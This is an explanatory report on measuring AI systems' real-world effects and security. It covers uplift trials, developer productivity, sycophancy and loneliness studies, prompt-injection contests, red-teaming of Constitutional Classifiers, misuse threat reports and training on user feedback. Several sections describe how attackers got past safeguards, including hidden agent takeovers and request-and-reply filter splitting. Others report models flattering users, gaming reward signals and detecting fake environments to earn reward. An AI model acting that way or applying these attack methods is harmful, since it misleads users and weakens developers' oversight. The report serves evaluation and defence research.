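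The uplift ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it. Two more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its result is not good evidence that the models had no effect.

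Other outcomes suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% without (p = 0.059). The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but the steps build on one another, so these are not 21 independent results. Across all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

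The benefit was clearer in biology tasks on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Its headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, while accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. Models did not clearly help with long written answers about virology, where beginners with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, a difference that could easily be chance. The computer and laboratory experiments used different people and tasks, so physical work may not explain all of the difference between their results.

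The laboratory records suggest some reasons for this result. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials for assembling DNA, although analysing sequences seems like a task suited to a language model. Beginners may not have known enough to notice the errors. People with models requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. The models helped most clearly with growing cells, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

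Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. The users' growing doubts fit the main result better than the forecasters' optimism did, but a developer who relied on those doubts might have missed the progress on the intermediate steps.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

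In the medicine and biology trials, the models' own abilities poorly predicted what people achieved with them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, tested whether users can tell how much an AI tool helps them. In the study, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

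The programmers described each task before chance decided whether they could use AI for it, so they could not choose easier tasks to suit the tool. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, between February and June 2025. The researchers measured the effect as:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

They adjusted for the expected difficulty of each task and got an S of 0.19, which means that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had shortened it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, forecasting average reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

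The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which a person can only judge by comparing the task they did with a version of it that never happened. Customers face the same problem when a company asks how much time its chatbot saved them.

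Many of the programmers also kept using Cursor, and some said that AI made the work less tiring. They may have had good reason to keep using a tool that slowed them down, but a company that took their continued use as a sign of faster work would have been wrong.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other settings. The programmers they studied knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and old, with strict quality standards. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a company trial in which programmers with AI were about 21% faster. The trial used an artificial task, which makes it easier to compare people but is less like their normal work.

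METR tried to update its result with newer tools in an experiment that began in August 2025 (METR, 2026). Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

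METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they held back certain tasks. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

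The missing people and tasks are probably those AI helps most, so the true saving may be larger than the table suggests. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before. The slowdown therefore describes the tools of early 2025 and should not be quoted as a fact about current ones. METR (2025) had already described the finding that people estimate AI's effect badly as much more reliable than the slowdown. The follow-up does not overturn that finding, but the true effect is now too uncertain to tell whether programmers still misjudge it by as much.

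Users' own estimates have meanwhile gone up. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When respondents were asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Part of the difference may come from people using AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small project.

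METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR leans towards thinking that this made their answers more accurate, though they may have overcorrected. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, which weakens the survey, but it gives little reason to accept users' estimates without checking them.

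Records of the work also leave the real benefit uncertain. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), seven staff members appeared to save time by factors of roughly 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they gave to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real benefit because they cover only work people chose to hand over.

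### Advice that people rated more highly

A programmer who overestimates a tool loses time, but bad personal advice can also hurt people who never used the chatbot, such as a friend or partner. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied sycophancy in advice about personal conflicts.

The researchers first tested 11 models. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes a post by a person who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intentions and called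 the lack of bins unfortunate.

The researchers then ran two experiments to test how such answers affect people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the human verdict. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to be sycophantic or not. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7, and the table shows how the sycophantic version changed the average answer.

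| Participants' answers | Written dilemma | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that compared the two versions by ratings, trust or willingness to use them again would have chosen the one that made people less willing to apologise. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was sycophantic.

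Before release, any developer could have counted how often a model sides with people whom others consider wrong. In this case, that simple test would have given a better warning than users' opinions because it measures the behaviour that caused the harm. A test of factual accuracy would probably have missed that behaviour.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that a single conversation reduced people's willingness to make amends. However, they measured intentions. In the earlier experiments, participants said what they were willing to do, and nobody checked whether they apologised or came back to the chatbot.

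The effects would probably be smaller in an average conversation, because the researchers chose written dilemmas in which GPT-4o had disagreed with the human verdict. In the participants' own conflicts, the chatbot had only the participant's side of the story. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and the less sycophantic version may have made them too willing to give in. The experiments compared two kinds of chatbot but had no group without advice, so they do not show whether people would be better off using neither.

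### Loneliness and heavy use

A conversation that pleases someone today could still leave them worse off a month later. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*).

Researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the outcomes that the researchers had registered in advance: loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

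Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned voice or topic on any of the four outcomes. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

In this trial, only the result on voice and topic comes from random assignment. The trial did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, loneliness may have led them to use it more, or something else, such as losing a job, may have caused both. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one makes people lonelier.

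A company could still look at heavy use to find users who may need help, because a signal can predict a problem without causing it, as a cough can help a doctor recognise pneumonia. Many companies treat heavy use as a sign of success, but these results suggest that it can also be a sign of trouble. To find out whether limiting use would help, a company would have to assign the limits at random.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to a chatbot every day for a week. On four of the seven days, they were less lonely after the conversation than a control group. They had expected the chatbot to help less than it did, whereas the programmers had expected more help than they got, so a developer can't correct users' estimates by always lowering them.

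Relief straight after a conversation may not last. In a later experiment with new university students, reported by 404 Media, texting a randomly chosen person had a significant effect on loneliness, but talking to a chatbot did not. The same laboratory surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and found that those who reported more chatbot use also reported more loneliness. That study was not a randomised trial either, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot use or the loneliness came first.

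### How large a trial needs to be

In most medical trials, researchers worry about approving a treatment that does not work. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers testing models for dangerous abilities should worry more about the opposite mistake, missing a model that helps people cause harm. They recommend enrolling enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold increase.

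A standard formula gives the approximate number of people needed in each group. With p₁ for the success rate without the model and p₂ for the rate with it, a 5% significance threshold and a 95% chance of detection:

n ≈ 13 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

In the laboratory trial, 6.6% of people succeeded without a model. Detecting a fivefold increase from that rate would take about 53 people per group, and the trial was large enough for that. Detecting a doubling would take about 530 per group, which means having more than 1,000 people in a laboratory for eight weeks.

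Whether the trial is reassuring therefore depends on how much extra success a regulator would tolerate. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend setting that limit in advance and checking whether the whole range of plausible effects falls below it. The range for the laboratory result extends to 2.62, so the result would pass if the limit were a fivefold increase and fail if it were a doubling. The result applies only to beginners using mid-2025 models on separate tasks, with the equipment already in place.

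Trials of this size are also useless for estimating rare failures. Simulations and samples of real traffic are much better suited to that problem.

Short trials also don't show how people change over time. In the trials of medical advice, laboratory work and programming, researchers measured what people achieved while they had the AI. Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that evaluators should also measure what people can do without it after a period of use, because getting help with a task can mean they learn less. A programmer who finishes sooner but slowly loses the ability to spot mistakes would look like a success in most of these trials.

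### Keeping up with new models

Large trials take months, and developers release new models in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the laboratory trial ended, so participants could use it only in the last part. By the time the researchers published their results in February 2026, OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating the uplift of a new model from its benchmark scores, with a formula fitted to earlier trials:

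U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight that shows how much the uplift changes with that score. Researchers would then need new trials only as spot checks or when the formula predicted a dangerous increase. This would be a sensible use of cheap tests if the weights were reliable, but estimating them requires trials of many models on comparable tasks. One large laboratory trial is not enough to estimate them, and its results give some reason to doubt that the usual biology benchmarks would predict uplift well.

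Tools also become harder to study as they become popular, because fewer people will agree to work without them. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and a return to assigned tasks. Each would mean fewer people or tasks are missing from the trial, though assigned tasks are less like real work.

A company can avoid much of this difficulty with an A/B test, which randomly gives each customer one of two versions, so nobody has to give up the tool. It could test current models, and on far more people than any of these trials included. But the company would have to measure something other than approval, such as whether the code still worked a month later or whether a patient went to the right doctor.

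## Contests and field tests with attackers

Unlike most people in randomised trials, attackers have a reason to try to get around an AI system's safeguards, and when one approach fails they try another. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that make a system break its rules, therefore depends on who is attacking and how long they persist, as well as on the system.

### Why known attacks make a system look too safe

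Before release, developers often run a fixed set of known attacks against a model and count how many succeed. This score is closer to a best case than an average one for the model's safeguards, because developers can keep adjusting the safeguards until they stop every attack in the set. Real attackers see what the safeguards block and design new attacks.

Researchers faced this problem years ago with image-recognition systems. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defined an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the developer then changes the defence, someone has to attack the new version too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explained that older attacks are a poor substitute because they were tuned to earlier defences and may fail against a new one that is no stronger. For *On Adaptive Attacks to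 Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), researchers read the papers behind thirteen published defences, looked for weaknesses the original tests might have missed, and built attacks to exploit them.

Average success rates can also understate how much an attacker could achieve. If one attack works in 50 of 100 scenarios and another works in the other 50, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both will succeed in all 100. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends scoring a defence against the best attack for each case.

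### Success over repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a better than even chance after 69. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate from one of Anthropic's own tests and describes it as a meaningful risk.

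The formula can be badly wrong if the attempts are not independent. For example, attacks on a model might succeed 1% of the time on average across 100 scenarios. If every scenario is equally vulnerable, 100 attempts at each will break about 63 of them. But if attacks succeed 10% of the time in ten scenarios and never in the other 90, the average is still 1%, and 100 attempts at each will break only ten.

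Published results for Anthropic's models fall between these extremes. They come from prompt injection tests by Gray Swan, a company that organises attacks on AI systems to measure their security. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes those for the two later models. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

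| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The measured rates are all lower than the predictions, most clearly after 100 attempts, which suggests that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Readers can't work out the rates for repeated attempts if a developer publishes only the single-attempt rate. In a mid-2026 comparison of four developers' safety documents, VentureBeat found that Anthropic showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts, while OpenAI, Google and Meta did not.

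Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the twentieth attempt than on the first, and an attack that works once can often be reused or shared. The developer can partly limit k, the number of attempts, by suspending an account after a few suspicious ones. A test of the model alone will not measure that protection, because it is part of the service around the model.

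### A month of attacks on 22 models

A public competition gives attackers time and a reason to adapt their methods. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with sponsors including the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, for prizes worth $171,800. The agents had simulated tools and explicit rules, such as a ban on revealing other patients' records. An AI judge gave quick verdicts, and experts settled appeals.

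The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. The success rate per user session, which can contain many attempts, was 12.7%. That rate was 5.7% when the attacker talked to the agent directly and 27.1% when the attack arrived in material that the agent read. A developer who tested only direct conversation would have missed most of the danger. Participants also got every model to break every rule in the study at least once.

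The organisers then turned 4,700 of the strongest attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one query, the attacks produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, they produced close to 100% on most models. Because the organisers had chosen attacks that had already worked, these rates apply to a well-informed attacker rather than a typical one.

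More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable on average, but the relationship was weak and inconsistent. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but its robustness did not improve to match. The models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities, but attacks succeeded against them at very different rates. Letting a model reason for longer gave little or no protection. Ren and colleagues had found that results on many safety benchmarks mostly followed general ability, so robustness to attack seems to be one of the safety measurements that give developers information they don't get from ability tests.

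Attacks that beat the most robust models usually worked on weaker ones too. An attack found on one product is therefore a warning about others, which makes the competition more useful for prediction than one might expect from its simulated workplaces. The same attack could also make many products fail at once.

### Newer scores and the time it takes to break in

Dziemian (2026) reports on a second Gray Swan competition, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. This time they had to take control of an agent and hide this from its user, and they succeeded against every model.

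By 2026 the older benchmark had become too easy for Anthropic's models. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic replaced it with a benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. The table's scores for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from this new benchmark. On it, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, ten times as often as against Opus 5, and 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark.

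The gap is large enough to suggest a real difference in robustness, but Anthropic helped to build the benchmark where its own model did best. The benchmark is also a fixed set of attacks, so its 2.0% better predicts how Opus 5 will do against attackers who repeat known methods than against people who study it and invent new ones. The same caution applies to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even for new scenarios of the same kind, 129 results without a successful attack are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

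OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol look much lower than 20%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker and 3.77% for attacks hidden in outside content. These are average rates on different attacks, so they don't contradict the 20%. A customer would learn very little about which model was safer by comparing one company's average with another's rate after 15 attempts.

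Britain's AI Security Institute instead measures how much effort it takes to break a system's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its experts found universal jailbreaks, which override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. But finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly says the time needed generally rose from minutes to several hours. This measure accounts for adaptation, because the experts keep changing their approach until something works. It is also easier to interpret than a percentage, since a regulator can ask which attackers have that much skill and time. It is less informative about people who can copy a finished jailbreak from somebody else.

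### How Constitutional Classifiers fared against successive attackers

Anthropic has published enough about one safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers, to compare several kinds of test on it. These filters block dangerous requests and replies, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a model generates from written rules about what is allowed. It designed them particularly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of questions, because an amateur would need many reliable answers to make a weapon.

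| Stage | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test of an updated version | 10,000 generated attacks | Success fell from 86% without the filters to 4.4% with them |
| Paid red-teaming of an earlier prototype | 183 active participants, more than 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | Four people passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |
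| Later tests of the original two-filter design | 695,000 queries | 13 high-risk vulnerabilities |
| Redesigned system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 queries, about 1,700 hours | One high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak |

In the automated test described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the filters stopped most attacks of known kinds, but about 440 of the 10,000 got through. That number doesn't show whether one person could use a single method to get answers to every question, so testing for that required people who would keep working on a method.

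The paid programme came first and tested a stricter prototype that refused too many harmless requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* how Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. One report at first seemed to qualify, but it resulted from a mistake in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending participants text after a filter had flagged it. An automated test of the filters alone could easily have missed this fault, because the filter had worked.

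The public challenge offered eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. If Anthropic had ended it on the fifth day, it could have reported that hundreds of people had failed. The challenge also exposed faults in the automatic grader, which refused to grade about 1% of submissions.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. The grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated persistent users and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

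*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing revealed a weakness in the design itself. One filter checked the request and another checked the reply, so attackers could make the request and the reply each look harmless on its own. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities found in this design worked on every question and took an average of 27 hours to find. Anthropic switched to a filter that checks the reply together with the request, and testers then found two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries.

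Anthropic next built a version that needed less compute and filtered in two stages. Participants in its paid programme found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, but no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the programme's result had depended on who took part.

Testers found vulnerabilities in the final system at the lowest rate, about 5 per million queries compared with 19 per million for the original design. This is encouraging, but the final system's rate is based on one vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. At the original rate, testers would have found 3.7 on average in that many queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between some versions. The redesign addresses a known weakness, which is a better reason to think it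 is an improvement than the difference in rates.

The attackers showed how hard the filters were to defeat, but no contest could measure how often the filters would get in the way of ordinary users, because its participants are all trying to get forbidden answers. To measure that, Cunningham and colleagues ran the final filters in the background on a month of conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The filters flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000.

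### How developers noticed real abuse

Contests show what people can do when a company invites them to attack. Developers also publish threat reports on abuse they have detected and stopped.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at several operations a second.

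Each task that the group gave Claude looked legitimate by itself, so a test that graded one exchange at a time might have found nothing wrong. The group had already started its campaign when its sustained activity revealed it. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banned the accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began developing systems to give earlier warning.

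This feedback loop worked in that real use revealed a kind of abuse and the safeguards changed. But the signal, a pattern of behaviour across many requests, came from monitoring rather than from anything users said, and it came too late for some of the victims.

Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), shows that abuse can last for weeks when it passes for normal business. It covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, which the company chose as notable rather than typical. In one, criminals stole the key a company's software used to access an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

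Threat reports can't show what share of attacks a developer catches. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year. If bans doubled the next year, the cause could be more abuse or better detection. A developer could find out which by paying testers to misuse the live product under controlled conditions. If its monitors caught 60 of the testers' 100 accounts, 600 real bans would suggest about 1,000 abusive accounts. The true figure would be higher if real attackers were harder to catch than the testers.

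For the same reason, these reports can't show whether pre-release scores predict attacks after release. That would require knowing the success rate of real attacks, including the ones nobody detected. The contests support the narrower conclusion that scores from fixed attacks can reveal large differences between models but are unreliable estimates of how often a determined person will succeed.

### Why ratings and adoption miss successful attacks

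Successful attacks may not show up in user complaints, because the attackers are satisfied and their victims are often not users. In the case of the stolen key, three weeks of attacks could have looked from the outside like a paying business that found the product useful.

When an attacker takes over another person's agent, the victim is a user who could report it if they noticed. The second Gray Swan competition required participants to hide the takeover, and they managed this with every model. A user may be satisfied with an agent that finished the assigned job, unaware that it also sent a file to a stranger.

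GTG-1002's one complaint was that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. An honest programmer would complain about the same fault. Fixing it would please both, but it would also make the model more dangerous in the operators' hands. The resulting higher ratings would be accurate evidence of usefulness but no evidence of safety from misuse.

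Weaker safeguards can even get better ratings. Legitimate users notice when a filter blocks a harmless chemistry question, but not when it keeps a weapon recipe from somebody else. A company that loosened its filters to improve satisfaction would see the benefit in its data within days, while the harm might only appear months later in a police investigation, if at all.

### Bug bounties and public challenges

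Of the feedback loops available to developers, bug bounties suit deliberate attacks best. They pay outsiders to report weaknesses, which gives a successful attacker a reason to tell the developer. User feedback works when failures are frequent, visible, traceable and recoverable, but most successful abuse lacks several of these traits. A bounty draws many attempts to cause a rare failure, rewards participants for revealing it, and records exactly how it happened, usually without harming anyone.

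A bounty's rules and prizes also limit what people report. Anthropic paid for methods that worked across a set list of weapons questions, so a participant who noticed some other danger would have had less reason to spend 30 hours on it. People with the most valuable attacks may prefer to keep or sell them, and the prizes would do little to attract a state-sponsored group.

A bounty that nobody wins is therefore hard to interpret. One public prompt-injection challenge had 6,000 failed attempts. If those were independent samples of all future attacks, they would put the success rate below about 0.05%. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) says they provide "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach, and he still advises against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage.

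Bounties also attract attackers. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had broken into. He also appeared to search other people's bounty submissions for information about his targets. Publishing weaknesses helps other defenders, but a company needs to fix them first.

Fast repair matters more as attackers automate the testing of their tools. One espionage group in the same report used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its tools, and to keep changing the tools until they went undetected. An annual challenge would be far too slow against a group like that. Developers can find and fix weaknesses faster by keeping a bounty open after release and trying each new attack on the next version, but they also need people who can verify the reports and the authority to change safeguards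 quickly.

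## Experiments that train models on user feedback

When someone reports a weakness through a bug bounty, people at the company decide what to change. A developer can also train a model directly on its users' reactions, so the model changes without anyone working out what was wrong. This is the most direct feedback loop available, and researchers have tested it on real products and simulated users.

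### How a reaction becomes training

Developers already train chatbots on human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually relies on paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Training on user feedback replaces these annotators with users. A typical cycle has five steps.

1. The company picks a reaction it can count, such as a thumbs-up, and records which replies received it.
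2. Researchers train a reward model to predict how likely a reply is to get that reaction.
3. They train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.
4. They run an A/B test of the new version against the current one.
5. If the new version does better, it replaces the old one, and the company starts collecting reactions to it.

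Some companies skip the second step and train on the reactions themselves.

Users far outnumber annotators, cost nothing, and know what they wanted from the conversation. But nobody asks them to check facts, and some are hostile. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that people with no special access could spread false information through a model's answers by giving a small amount of malicious feedback.

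### Meta's experiment with heart emojis

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on "Love Reactions", the heart emojis that users can attach to Meta AI's replies. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. When the share of hearts on a new user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already like a product may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

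The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. They used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, then compared the scores with the change in hearts when each version went live. The correlation was 0.95. Developers can run this test before release, and it predicted users' reactions very well because it was built from such reactions. However, it did not measure safety. None of the ten versions had been trained directly for hearts, so the result also does not show that the score stays accurate once a model learns to raise it.

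The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to the heart score during training. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the heart score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
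| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the aggressive version runs from about 19% to 37%, so its gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The moderate version's interval runs from about 1% to 19%. Both calculations treat every prompt as independent, but one person may send dozens, so the moderate version's gain is less certain than its interval implies. The aggressive version's 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies.

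The helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, although Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the hearts increased "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The helpfulness score comes from another reward model.

The aggressive version also learned to end conversations at the wrong time. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The model answered one greeting with a remark about how nice it had been to chat, and it responded to several messages of gibberish in a row with a farewell. Replies from both versions trained on hearts contained about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's.

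Goodbyes probably account for little of the gain in hearts. If they earn hearts at roughly double the usual rate, a rise from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would explain only two or three points of the 28% increase. Most of the rest may have come from the more cheerful tone that the researchers noticed throughout the replies. The change in tone is harder to judge than a misplaced farewell, because some users may have been better off with a warmer chatbot. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and Cheng and colleagues found that people seeking relationship advice preferred a chatbot that made them less willing to apologise. The Meta experiment did not measure whether users benefited.

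The reward model had two other faults that matter for safety. It was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a reply that refuses their request. Filtering the training data for such cases helped only slightly.

### Cursor's retraining within hours

Cursor, the code editor that most programmers in METR's first trial used, trains models on what users do with the code it generates. The results below are self-reported, and the company does not publish margins of error.

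Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and nothing if it stays silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

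0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by offering a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors.

After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), assuming they used the editor about as much. The main benefit to users was fewer unwanted interruptions. These results don't show that the accepted code was any better.

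Speed matters because the method needs reactions to the exact version it is training, and each update makes earlier reactions out of date. Tab's cycle took one and a half to two hours.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which they can update as often as every five hours. They favor training on live use because it involves real people, whereas developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, and a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano described another problem that live training avoids. A model sometimes detects that its environment is fake and tries tricks there to get a better reward.

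In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The new version was also about 10% faster. These gains are modest, but they may add up to a large one if a company can repeat them several times a week.

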